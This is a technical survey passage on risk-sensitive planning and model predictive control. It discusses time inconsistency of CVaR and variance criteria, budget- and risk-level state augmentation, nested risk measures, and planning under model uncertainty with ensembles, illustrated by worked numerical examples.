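- Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, find the global optimum for the long-run average and the variance per step. Each time their algorithm solves the problem for one guess y, it can rule out a set of worse policies, and it finishes after finitely many rounds. As the earlier example of the two machines showed, however, the variance per step can be very different from the variance of the total.
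- Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, considers only policies that have a prescribed expected total from every state. The variation in expected total between next states then depends only on the current action, so the variance accumulates step by step like an ordinary discounted cost. But the requirement may leave few policies to choose from, or none. In the waste example, prescribing the expected cost of the lucky state would already fix the amount of waste.

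### Commitment, re-planning and equilibrium

The economist Robert Strotz described three kinds of decision-maker in the 1950s, and *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) uses his classification in a survey of time inconsistency. A precommitter solves the problem once and follows the resulting plan. A naive decision-maker solves it again at every step without expecting to change course later. A sophisticated one cannot bind their future choices but predicts them correctly and chooses the best current action given those choices. The result is an equilibrium between the decision-maker's present and future selves, in which none of them gains by changing only their own action.

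The three can behave differently. Suppose the CVaR planner in the first example can also avoid the first coin flip by accepting a cost of 13.5 at the start.

| Approach | At the start | In the bad state | CVaR of the total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | accepts the flip | gambles | 13 | 6.5 |
| Naive re-planning | accepts the flip | takes the sure 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Equilibrium | pays 13.5 | does not arise | 13.5 | 13.5 |

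The naive planner accepts the flip because it expects a score of 13, but it ends up with 14. The equilibrium planner predicts that it would take the sure 4, so it declines the flip and accepts a cost of 13.5. It does better than the naive planner by the original criterion, but its expected cost is almost twice as high.

*Machine Learning and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation for Optimal Decumulation* (2023), a study of spending in retirement, considers an objective that combines expected withdrawals and CVaR. If the retiree keeps the tail threshold calculated at the start, the committed plan is also the time-consistent plan for a modified objective, so there is no reason to abandon it. This answers the common objection that nobody would carry out a committed plan because at some point they would prefer another. In the coin-flip example, a planner that keeps its original reserve of between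 0 and 10 still gambles in the bad state. A committed controller can therefore use new measurements and re-plan as often as it likes, if it keeps the threshold and tracks the cost accumulated so far.

Sometimes circumstances prevent a planner from changing its decision. Karnam, Ma and Zhang (2016), in *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems*, mention contracts that an employer cannot rewrite once work has begun. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) defines consistency by comparing a later choice only with the options still open to the planner, so a planner that can't change its decision is automatically consistent.

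Karnam and colleagues also show that an investor can sometimes keep to the original plan by changing the criterion over time. In their mean-variance example, the weight on variance must be higher when the investor's wealth is ahead and lower when it is behind. No choice of weight works in the waste example, because the lucky state has no variance left. Their formula for the weight depends on the optimal plan, so it explains the plan but does not help to find it.

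A standard MPC controller re-plans naively if its criterion is time-inconsistent. If the model is correct, naive re-planning can never do better by the original criterion than committing to the initial policy. Re-planning lets a controller respond to model errors that a stored policy would miss, but the controller could also do this while keeping the original threshold.

The equilibrium approach restores a form of backward recursion, in which the planner finds the last decision first, then each earlier decision given the later ones. But as Karnam and colleagues stress, the score at the start generally differs from the best achievable one, so an equilibrium does not solve the original problem. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz calculate the loss for an investor who weighs expected final wealth against its variance. In each period, a risky asset either gains four times the interest rate or loses an amount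 equal to it, with equal probability. The improvement in the score over holding only the safe asset grows like compound interest at 4% per period under the committed plan, and like simple interest at 4% under the equilibrium plan. With their risk parameter set to 1, the improvements after 20 periods are 1.19 and 0.80.

Dang and Chen (2025), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, report that time-consistent equilibrium strategies for mean and CVaR can ignore the saver's current wealth when a lump sum is invested at the start. In that case, they do little better than a fixed split between shares and bonds. Under these strategies, the investor recalculates the tail threshold from current wealth at each step, whereas most savers have a fixed minimum in mind.

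Dang and Chen therefore replace CVaR with the buffered probability of exceedance. CVaR is the average over a tail containing a fixed fraction of cases, while the buffered probability is the fraction of cases in a tail whose average is fixed at a "disaster level". The two measures lead to equivalent sets of optimal plans under commitment, but not in equilibrium. In a market model fitted to 88 years of US data, the equilibrium strategy with a fixed disaster level did better than the equilibrium CVaR strategy at both the 5th and 95th percentiles for the same average final wealth. It also had a better CVaR, but a lower median. Part of the odd behaviour therefore comes from the risk measure rather than from the consistency requirement itself.

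Equilibrium is also a weak requirement in continuous time. It rules out gains from changing the plan for a vanishingly short period, but *Time consistent portfolio management* (2010) points out that a longer change might benefit every decision-maker who acts during it.

### Whether inconsistency is irrational

In *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, Chow and Pavone give three examples of behaviour they call irrational. A controller may deliberately incur losses, judge a state dangerous even though it is favourable under every possible outcome, or declare a problem feasible even though it later proves infeasible in every case.

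A planner with a variance penalty can seek losses because the penalty is not monotone. Time inconsistency is not the cause, since in the waste example the committed plan wastes 5 and re-planning removes the waste. A planner with a monotone criterion such as CVaR can be time-inconsistent, but it never improves its score by wasting money. Evening out results is also not always wasteful. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a manufacturing process that deposits material on components, where the engineer wants a large amount on each but also wants the components to be alike. It is then sensible to deposit less on a component that has already received a lot.

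Even coherent risk measures can produce contradictory assessments at different times. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (2015) gives an example with two moves, each up or down, where the cost is 100 if the moves differ and 0 if they match. The probability of an up move is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the planner scores each prospect by the higher of the two expected costs. After the first move, whatever its direction, the score is 60, so the planner would prefer a sure cost of 50. Before the first move the score is 48, so it prefers the uncertain cost. The preference changes because the initial score applies the same probability to both moves, while the later score uses whichever probability is worse for the second move, which depends on the outcome of the first.

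Limits on CVaR can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a rule requires the CVaR at α = 0.5 to be at most 0. One state leads to a cost of 4 with probability 25% and −4 otherwise, and another leads to a sure cost of 0. Both meet the limit exactly. But before a fair coin flip between the two states, the CVaR is 1, so a planner would reject the flip even though it would accept either outcome. This happens because the worst half of all cases before the flip includes zeros from the second state in place of the −4s that offset the cost of 4 in the first.

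A contradiction between two scores does harm only if the planner acts on both. In the coin-flip example, suppose the planner takes the sure cost of 4 in the bad state by default. At the start, it will accept an extra cost of 0.5 to arrange the gamble instead, since this lowers the CVaR from 14 to 13.5. If it then reaches the bad state, it will accept a further cost of 1 to return to the sure cost, since 5 is better than 6. Its total cost is then 0.5 or 15.5, which is higher in both cases than the 0 or 14 it would have incurred by doing nothing. A robot could make the same mistake by driving towards one route and then turning back to another.

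This is a strong argument against naive re-planning, but not against CVaR. A committed planner would pay the 0.5 and then gamble as planned, and an equilibrium planner would foresee the second payment and decline the first. Defenders of commitment can add that the original plan is still the best by its own criterion, and that the planner had already considered the bad state and decided what to do there.

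How strong this reply is depends on what the criterion is for. If a regulator judges an operator by the average cost of the worst half of many runs, gambling in the bad state scores 13 and taking the sure cost scores 14, so the operator has good reason to gamble even after losing 10. If the criterion instead describes how much risk the operator will accept from now on, it is hard to see why a cost of 0 that can no longer occur should affect the choice. He and Zhou doubt that anyone can rank the three kinds of decision-maker, because there is no common standard for comparing them. Controllers often have such a standard, since designers usually test them over many runs from a fixed starting state and score the total cost. By that standard, commitment is best when the model is right.

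## Criteria that survive re-planning: extra state and nested risk

A CVaR planner changes its plan when it re-plans because it scores each new plan on a different tail of the cost distribution. A designer can prevent this by having the planner keep scoring the total cost from the start of the task, with an extra variable that records how the task has gone so far. This preserves the usual meaning of CVaR but makes the problem larger. The designer can instead use a nested risk measure, for which re-planning gives the original plan again. This keeps the problem small, but the score is much harder to interpret.

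### The remaining budget as an extra state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published an exact method for CVaR in 2011. It uses the reserve formula, which minimizes s + E[max(Z − s, 0)]/α over the threshold s. For a fixed s, only the expected overshoot, E[max(Z − s, 0)], depends on the plan. Dynamic programming can minimize this expectation if the planner knows how much of the threshold remains. This budget, b, starts at s and falls by the cost of each step, so it can become negative. Let W_t(x, b) be the lowest expected overshoot from time t onwards, starting in state x with budget b. Working backwards, the planner computes

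W_N(x, b) = max(c_N(x) − b, 0)

W_t(x, b) = min over u of E[ W_{t+1}(f(x, u, w), b − c_t(x, u)) ]

It then calculates s + W₀(x₀, s)/α for a range of thresholds and keeps the lowest value.

An example from Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, shows the method at work. Converted from rewards to costs, it begins with a fair coin flip between two states. In state 2 the cost is −10, a gain. In state 1 the planner can accept a cost of 0 or take a gamble that costs 50 with probability 40% and −100 otherwise. With α = 0.5, the search over thresholds gives:

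| Threshold s | Best action in state 1 | Expected overshoot | s + overshoot/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | gamble | 40 | 30 |
| −10 | sure 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | sure 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | either | 0 | 50 |

The lowest score is 0, so the planner should decline the gamble. Calculating the CVaR directly leads to the same choice, since it is 0 with the sure cost and 14 with the gamble. The method is exact because the searches over thresholds and policies are both minimizations, which the planner can carry out in either order.

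The resulting policy depends on the state and the budget, so the controller can re-plan at any time as long as it keeps the original threshold.

When the budget is exhausted and later costs cannot be negative, every further unit of cost adds to the overshoot, so the planner minimizes expected cost. This is why the committed planner gambled in the bad state of the previous section. When the budget is so large that no outcome can exceed it, the expected overshoot is zero for every action, so the planner has no reason to prefer lower-cost actions. A designer can break such ties by expected cost.

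The main drawback is computing time. The budget is a continuous variable, so the planner needs a grid of budget values for every physical state. In Smith and Chapman's stormwater test, this raised the computing time from 10 minutes to 136 hours. The method also assumes that the task has a fixed end. In ordinary MPC, the horizon moves forward at every step, so the stored budget soon applies to a different total from the one the controller is predicting.

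### Charging for the overshoot step by step

Bäuerle and Ott's recursion has a further weakness when a planner learns from experience or has an infinite horizon. It assigns no cost until the final step, where it assigns the whole overshoot, and an infinite horizon has no final step.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, study this problem for discounted costs, where each step has β times the weight of the step before. The budget then changes according to

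b′ = (b − c)/β

where dividing by β expresses the remaining budget in the next step's units. They show that the original recursion has a useless solution, in which the expected overshoot is zero everywhere. It is the only bounded solution. The correct one is unbounded, because the overshoot grows without limit as the budget becomes more negative. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee therefore covers only a restricted class of starting guesses, and a neural network or a learning algorithm can't easily be kept within it.

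The remedy is to charge each step for the change in overshoot that it causes:

charge = max(c − b, 0) − max(−b, 0)

The charge for a step is zero while the total stays within budget, and negative when a gain reduces an existing overshoot. The discounted charges add up to the final overshoot minus the initial overshoot, max(−s, 0), which is constant for a given threshold. Adding this constant back gives the same CVaR as before.

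Muni and colleagues illustrate the charges with a short trajectory whose step costs are −1, 3, −1 and then 0 forever, with β = 0.5 and s = 0.

| Step | Cost | Budget before | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The discounted charges sum to 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The discounted total cost is −1 + 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which exceeds the threshold of zero by the same amount.

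With these charges, the recursion has a single bounded solution and converges to it from any bounded guess. The planner can also limit the budget to the range between minus and plus the largest possible total, since the solution is constant beyond it. For costs that are never negative, Muni and colleagues prove that a grid with spacing Δ changes the optimal CVaR by at most

βΔ/((1 − β)α)

Rounding the budget one way gives a lower bound on the true value, and rounding it the other way gives an upper bound. Guaranteeing a small error takes many budget levels when α is small. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.05, the error bound is 380 times the spacing between levels. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost is at most 20, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 takes about 15,200 budget levels for each physical state. The actual error may be much smaller.

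With Muni and colleagues' learning algorithm, once the agent has observed a state, action, cost and next state, it can calculate the next budget for every possible current budget and update them all. They tested it on a small map where each move cost 1 and entering a crater cost 10. With 5,000 budget levels, the learned policies agreed closely with those from dynamic programming for most values of α. As α fell, the robot switched from a short route to a longer one with fewer craters. At small α, the policies from both algorithms had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy, as expected. Muni and colleagues did not measure how much the step-by-step charges speed up learning compared with the original recursion, and their test problem had few enough states to list in a table.

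### The risk level as an extra state

The range of useful budgets depends on the size of the costs, and many researchers looked for an extra variable with a fixed range. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method relies on a formula that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved for a fixed policy:

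CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of E[ ξ(x₁) · CVaR_{αξ(x₁)}(Z | x₁) ]

As in the dual form of CVaR, an adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor ξ(x₁), which is at most 1/α and averages 1. The level in each next state is then αξ(x₁). For example, if the worst 5% of cases include every case that passes through some state, the level in that state is 1 and the planner should be risk-neutral there.

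This formula correctly describes how the original tail divides among the next states. Chow and colleagues turned it into a method for choosing actions by minimizing over the action at each step. Without discounting, their recursion is

V(x, y) = min over u of { c(x, u) + max over ξ of E[ ξ(x′)·V(x′, yξ(x′)) ] }

where y is the current level. They stated that its solution is the optimal CVaR for every starting state and level, and several later algorithms relied on this.

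Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the claim is false, however fine the grid of levels. Their counterexample is the problem in the first table above. At α = 0.5, the adversary can give state 1 any weight ζ from 0 to 1, and the level in state 1 is then also ζ. The scores are:

| Weight on state 1 | Sure 0 | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
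| 1 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

If the planner commits to the sure cost, the worst weight is 1 and the score is 0. If it commits to the gamble, the worst weight is 0.4 and the score is 14, so the best attainable CVaR is 0. In the recursion, however, the planner sees the weight before choosing and takes the lower score in each row. The adversary's best choice is then a weight of 0.6, and the recursion returns −4. In terms of rewards, the recursion gives a CVaR of 4 when the best attainable is 0.

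The error comes from exchanging a minimum and a maximum. The planner actually fixes its policy first, and the worst cases follow from that policy, so the planner has no weight to observe when it reaches state 1. Letting the planner choose after the adversary can never raise the score, so the recursion never overestimates the optimal CVaR. It sometimes underestimates it, which is the worse error for a method meant to guard against disasters.

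The wrong score can also lead to the wrong action. Hau and colleagues give a second problem with three actions in state 1. At α = 0.5, the recursion computes a CVaR of −100 and selects one of two actions whose true CVaR is 0, while the third action has a better CVaR of −50. The recursion never selects the third action, although it is the only optimal action for α between 0.375 and 0.6875. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α between 0 and 1.

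They also examined similar recursions for other criteria. One for entropic value-at-risk gives the wrong score even for a fixed policy. VaR does have a correct recursion. The VaR of the cost is a minimum over the ways of dividing the level among the next states, so the order of this minimization and the planner's own can be swapped.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure as a contradiction between levels. In the three-action problem, the policy from the recursion takes action 2 in state 1 if the level is at most 0.5 and action 1 if it is higher. The recursion reaches state 1 with a level of 0.5, so the policy takes action 2. But with action 2, state 1 contains all of the worst half of cases, so its level should be 1, and at that level the policy would take action 1. No level fits both the action and the true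 tail, and the recursion uses a milder tail. A policy that ignores the level can't produce this contradiction, which is why Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for such policies.

Even if the calculation were repaired, a policy that depends only on the state and the current level could not be optimal for every starting level. In the same problem, the best actions for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are actions 2, 3 and 1, but the level on reaching state 1 is 0.5 in all three cases. Such a policy takes the same action each time, so it is wrong for at least two of the three. Godbout and Durand recommend finding a separate policy for each starting level. They describe Bäuerle and Ott's method as having the same limitation, which seems too harsh. That method's recursion for W does not contain α, so a single table serves every level, and only the final search over thresholds has to be repeated.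 Muni and colleagues used one run in this way for their whole range of α.

### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure avoids the extra variable by giving up the CVaR of the total cost. It applies a risk functional ρ to one step at a time, starting from the end:

c₀ + ρ( c₁ + ρ( c₂ + … + ρ(c_N) … ) )

Each ρ acts on the uncertainty that remains at that point about the next state. The planner therefore reduces everything after the next step to one number for each possible next state, then applies ρ to those numbers.

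The backward recursion follows from two of the coherence axioms. By translation, a cost that is already certain can move outside ρ. By monotonicity, lowering the score of the continuation from any next state cannot raise the overall score, so the planner can optimize each continuation separately. With V_N(x) = c_N(x), this gives

V_t(x) = min over u of { c_t(x, u) + ρ( V_{t+1}(f(x, u, w)) ) }

Nested risk changes risk-neutral dynamic programming only by replacing the expectation with ρ. Nesting gives the same score as applying the criterion once to the total cost when ρ is expected cost or the exponential criterion, but usually not when ρ is CVaR. Nesting the variance penalty does not justify the recursion, because the penalty is not monotone.

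Since V_t depends only on the physical state and the time, a planner that solves the problem again later, with the same end time, finds the same actions. In the bad-state example at α = 0.5, a planner using nested CVaR chooses the sure cost of 4 both before and after the coin flip. Its plan scores 14, whereas the best plan under ordinary CVaR scored 13. It would therefore accept a cost of 13.5 to avoid the flip, as the equilibrium planner did.

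Nesting also removes contradictions between scores. Suppose two cost sequences are the same up to some time, and from then on one is judged no riskier than the other in every state. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* calls a risk measure consistent if that sequence is then also judged no riskier at earlier times. In the example with two up or down moves, the prospect scored 60 after either first move but only 48 before it. Its nested score before the first move is also 60, because both continuations score 60, so the planner prefers a sure cost of 50 throughout. The paper cites a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every consistent risk measure has this nested form.

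### The price of consistency

Applying CVaR at every step compounds its caution. Suppose that each of ten steps independently costs 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The expected total is 0.5, and the CVaR of the total at α = 0.05 is 2.25, but the nested CVaR at the same α is 10. The worst 5% of cases at each step consist entirely of the costly outcome, so the nested CVaR equals the total cost of the path on which all ten steps go wrong, which has probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

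Chow and colleagues explain the difference between the CVaR of the total cost and nested CVaR by how much an adversary may change the probabilities. For the CVaR of the total, the adversary may multiply the probability of a whole path by at most 1/α, so the factors it applies at the individual steps must have a product of at most 1/α. For nested CVaR, it may apply a factor of up to 1/α at every step. With α = 0.05 and ten steps, the limit on the factor for a whole path is 20 for the CVaR of the total and 20¹⁰ for nested CVaR.

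The effect also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If the costs of N steps are independent and Gaussian, each with standard deviation σ, the CVaR of the total adds 2.06σ√N to the mean at α = 0.05, while nested CVaR adds 2.06σN. Dividing the same period into four times as many steps, without changing the total variance, doubles the amount that nested CVaR adds. Designers would not normally expect a higher sampling rate to make a controller more risk-averse.

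A larger α at each step reduces caution, but no simple rule gives the right value. Setting α to 0.74, so that its tenth power is about 0.05, gives the ten-step example a score of only 0.67. An α of about 0.22 would match the score of 2.25, but it would not match ordinary CVaR for a different cost distribution or horizon.

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than ordinary CVaR. In the earlier example with limits on CVaR, the CVaR was 1 before the coin flip but 0 in each of the two possible states after it, so the nested score before the flip is 0.

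The timing of information can change the nested CVaR even if the distribution of the total cost stays the same. A planner that incurs a cost of 1 with probability 25% has a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.5 if a single draw decides the outcome. If two successive fair coin flips decide it, and the cost occurs only when both land heads, the nested CVaR is 1. This conflicts with Majumdar and Pavone's requirement that tasks with the same distribution of costs have the same risk. A regulator who sees only the operator's yearly totals could not calculate the nested CVaR.

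These are good reasons not to interpret nested CVaR at 5% as the average of the worst 5% of any set of outcomes. Muni and colleagues similarly object that nested policies are hard to interpret and often overly conservative. The case for nesting is that it is consistent and takes little computation.

### Nested risk in model predictive control

*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, by Singh, Chow, Majumdar and Pavone, uses nested coherent risk measures in a controller that re-plans at every step. It covers linear systems whose coefficients are random:

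x′ = A(w)x + B(w)u

The disturbance w takes one of finitely many values, independently at each step. Stage costs are quadratic, and the state and the action must stay within limits. The risk measure can be CVaR or any other coherent risk measure whose set of distributions has finitely many corners. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so its maximum over this set occurs at a corner, and the planner needs to check only the corners.

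Before the controller starts, the designer computes three things: a simple feedback rule u = Fx, a region around the target that the state can't leave under this rule, and a quadratic terminal cost V(x). Under the rule, the terminal cost has to satisfy

ρ( V(x′) ) < V(x) − stage cost

at every state except the target. Even with the most damaging distribution in the set, the expected fall in V then more than covers the cost of the step. In its original form this condition is hard to solve for F and V together, but the framework converts it into linear matrix inequalities, a type of convex constraint that standard solvers can handle.

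While running, the controller plans a feedback rule for each of the next N steps and minimizes the nested risk of the stage costs plus the terminal cost. Every possible final state must lie in the precomputed region. Singh and colleagues prove that if a feasible plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. They also prove that the nested risk of the squared distance from the target falls at least exponentially.

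This kind of stability is stricter than the usual kind, as one of their examples shows. At each step, a system's squared distance from the target is multiplied by 0.5 with probability 20% and by 1.1 with probability 80%. The average factor is 0.98, so the expected squared distance shrinks to zero. Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 averages over the worst half of cases at each step, which all have the factor 1.1, so the nested risk grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps, the expected squared distance is 0.36 times its starting value, while its nested CVaR is 117 times that value. The nested risk shrinks only for α above 0.96.

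It is debatable whether a designer should worry about such a system. The ordinary CVaR of a non-negative quantity at α = 0.5 is at most twice its mean, so the CVaR of the squared distance shrinks to zero along with its mean. The system fails only the nested test, which assumes a bad draw at every step. Failing that test is weak evidence of danger, although passing it is strong evidence of safety under the model.

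The framework is not fully time-consistent either, because its horizon moves forward at every step. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their controller only approximates the consistent solution to the infinite-horizon problem. The computation the controller needs also grows quickly with the horizon, as it does for the scenario trees of Sopasakis and colleagues.

### Adding up the risk of each step

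Some controllers minimize a sum of separate risks:

ρ(c₀) + ρ(c₁) + … + ρ(c_N)

Here each ρ applies to the distribution of one stage cost as predicted at the start. This objective is easy to confuse with nested risk, which also uses one risk functional per step, but in nested risk each ρ acts on both the stage cost and the scores of everything that follows. The following examples use CVaR for ρ.

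| Example | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR | Sum of each step's CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip decides whether a cost of 10 comes in the first or the second step (α = 0.5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ten independent steps, each with a 5% chance of costing 1 (α = 0.05) | 2.25 | 10 | 10 |
| A coin flip between a sure 0 and a gamble on 4 or −4, all in one step (α = 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum of the per-step CVaRs ignores how costs at different steps can offset each other. In the first row, the total is certain to be 10, but each step looks risky on its own. By subadditivity, the sum is never below the CVaR of the total, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on that risk. The sum suits an operator who has to answer for each period separately, such as a water authority with an hourly discharge target. For a battery or a delivery robot, it overstates the risk because a saving in one hour makes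 up for a loss in another.

The sum is not time-consistent. In the bad-state example, it gives the same scores as ordinary CVaR, so a planner that re-plans also switches from the gamble to the sure cost.

Schießl and colleagues studied re-planning with objectives of this kind in 2025. One of their examples is the unstable system

x′ = 1.5x + u + w

in which any displacement grows by half at each step unless the controller acts. The paths of the state had a narrower spread when the controller used CVaR than when it used expected cost.

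A simplified version shows one way this can happen. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the controller uses a proportional rule u = −kx, and each step costs x² + u². For expected cost, the best k is 1.09, and the position settles at a variance of 1.21. If the designer instead measures x² by its CVaR at α = 0.05 but still measures the effort u² by its average, the squared distance gets 5.6 times as much weight, because the average of the worst 5% of values of x² is 5.6 times its mean. The best k rises to 1.33, and the variance falls to 1.03. The variance can't fall below 1, because each new disturbance arrives before the controller can respond. If the designer applied CVaR to the whole stage cost, distance and effort would both get 5.6 times as much weight, and the best k would not change.

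A re-planning controller can still perform well in the long run despite the lack of consistency. Schießl and colleagues give conditions under which its average cost comes close to the best achievable as its horizon grows. The main condition is a turnpike property, which requires optimal plans over a long horizon to keep the state's distribution near the same stationary distribution most of the time, whatever the starting point. A small change in the starting distribution must also cause only a small change in the optimal cost. The controller then carries out actions from the part of each plan that leads towards the stationary distribution or stays near it, and discards the end of the plan, where the finite horizon distorts the actions most.

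## Planning when the model itself is uncertain

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the model's probabilities are correct. In practice a designer estimates them from limited data, so the planner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as gusts of wind, and it remains however much data the designer collects. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the model, such as not knowing the mass of a robot's load, which a few test lifts would reveal.

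If a robot carries the same load a thousand times, the effects of the gusts largely average out, but an error in the assumed mass affects every trip in the same direction.

### Three ways to apply CVaR to two models

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take three routes, and its designer considers two road models equally likely, one with a firm surface and one with ice. Costs are delays in minutes, and α is 0.5. When a model gives two possible delays for a route, they are equally likely.

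| Route | Firm road | Icy road | CVaR of pooled trajectories | CVaR of the models' expected costs | CVaR in the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level crossing | 0 or 14 | 0 or 14 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Hill | 6 | 6 or 12 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Pooling means drawing a model at random, then a trajectory from that model, and averaging the delay over the worst half of all the trajectories. This criterion selects the hill. The next column applies CVaR to the two models' average delays, which selects the level crossing. The last column takes the higher of the two models' CVaRs, which selects the detour.

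On a single trip, the customer does not care whether a long delay comes from a passing train or from the designer's ignorance of the ice, so pooling seems the natural choice. An operator who will make a thousand trips on the same unknown road has more reason to average within each model. The crossing will take about 7 minutes per trip on either surface, while the hill will take 6 or 9, depending on the surface. The worst-model criterion needs no probabilities for the models, but it gives a barely plausible model as much influence as a likely one. If the designer thought ice only 1% likely, the hill's first two scores would fall to 6.06, but the third would still be 12.

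In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study planners that compute the expected cost under each model and then apply any risk measure across the models. They prove that, under broad conditions, ordinary dynamic programming works only if that risk measure is the expectation, the worst case or the best case. A planner that uses CVaR across the models therefore needs another method, such as augmenting the state.

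### Ensembles of learned models

A common way to represent ignorance in a learned model is to train several copies, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. Each copy, or member, predicts a distribution for the next state. The spread within a member represents randomness, and disagreement between members represents ignorance:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

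If two ensemble members predict positions of 4 and 6, each with variance 1, the total variance is 2, with 1 from the members' predicted noise and 1 from the difference between their means. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) trains each member on its own random resample of the data, then replaces the ensemble with one Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The planner then doesn't need to sample members, but the shape of the distribution is lost. If the two members predicted 0 and 10 with little noise, the Gaussian would be centred on 5, which neither member predicts.

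The automated-driving controller in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty in the tail. It calculates a CVaR for each member, trains the driving policy on the average of these values, and uses their standard deviation as a measure of ignorance. The average alone is risk-neutral about which member is right. If one of two members predicts a cost of 0 with certainty and the other predicts 100 with certainty, the average CVaR is 50, while the pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 is 100.

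Ignorance about the model also persists over time, which affects how a planner should simulate trajectories. Suppose one ensemble member predicts a drift of +1 per step and the other a drift of −1. If the planner keeps the same member for a whole trajectory, the position after ten steps is +10 or −10, with a variance of 100. If it draws a member afresh at every step, most of the drift cancels and the variance is 10. Keeping the same member is right when the drift is fixed but unknown, but it makes the plan harder to optimize. Benyamine and colleagues note that even minimizing the average cost over several fixed models is NP-hard, whereas dynamic programming efficiently solves the version in which the model is redrawn at every step.

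Another difference is that the planner's actions can change how much its ignorance matters. For the systems identified from recorded data in *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026), the region of plausible outputs grows with the size of the planned inputs, while the noise does not. Learned models are also least reliable far from their training data, and an optimizer that searches many plans tends to find the ones whose costs the model underestimates. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two defences. MOPO, a method for learning policies from a fixed dataset, penalizes simulated steps in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty. RAMBO-RL trains the model as an adversary within a limited set of plausible dynamics.

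A planner that can still collect data may benefit from choosing uncertain actions rather than avoiding them, because it often learns by trying them. Agreement within an ensemble also doesn't prove that a prediction is right, since members trained on the same data can share an error.

### Which model errors CVaR guards against

CVaR protects against some model errors even without an ensemble. In its dual form, it is the highest expected cost that can result from changing the model's probabilities, if none is multiplied by more than 1/α. So if no trajectory is more than 1/α times as likely as the model predicts, a plan's true expected cost is at most its CVaR under the model. For example, at α = 0.05, plan A's true expected cost is at most its CVaR of 44 as long as the true probability of its large cost is at most 40%, which is 20 times the modelled 2%.

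Chow and colleagues showed that over many steps, the limit of 1/α applies to the product of the errors along a trajectory. If the true probabilities along a trajectory are 1.1 times the modelled ones at every step, the product stays within the limit of 20 at α = 0.05 for 31 steps but exceeds it at step 32.

The guarantee applies to the true expected cost, not the true CVaR. If the true probabilities can be up to twice the modelled ones, the true CVaR at 5% is at most the modelled CVaR at 2.5%, which is 84 for plan A.

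*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proves that when several models are pooled, the adversary can change both the probabilities of the models and the transition probabilities within them, but only by a combined factor of at most 1/α. On the hill route the factor is 2. The adversary can raise the probability of ice from 50% to 100%, or it can make the 12-minute delay certain whenever there is ice. Either change gives an expected delay of 9 minutes. Making both changes would give 12 minutes, the worst model's CVaR, but would require a factor of 4.

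CVaR gives no protection against outcomes that the model gives zero probability, because it only reweights the model's probabilities, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Suppose the model predicts that plan B always costs 10, but it actually costs 1,000 in 1% of cases and 10 in the rest. Its true expected cost is 19.9, but its modelled CVaR is 10 at every α. The same problem arises when a parameter is wrong. If a noiseless model predicts that a car will stop after 40 metres and it stops after 45, the model gave the actual outcome zero probability.

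Noise in the model helps only partly. If the model has Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 but the true mean is 1, values above 3.5 are more than 20 times as likely as predicted, so the guarantee at α = 0.05 fails even though such values occur in only 0.6% of cases.

### The variance penalty and a thin tail

The variance penalty can also be written as a game against an adversary who changes the probabilities. The adversary now has no fixed limit, but pays a charge that grows with the square of the changes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that models with a charge in place of a limit are sometimes called "soft-robust". For the score E[Z] + λ·Var[Z], the adversary's best factor for an outcome with cost z is

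1 + 2λ(z − E[Z])

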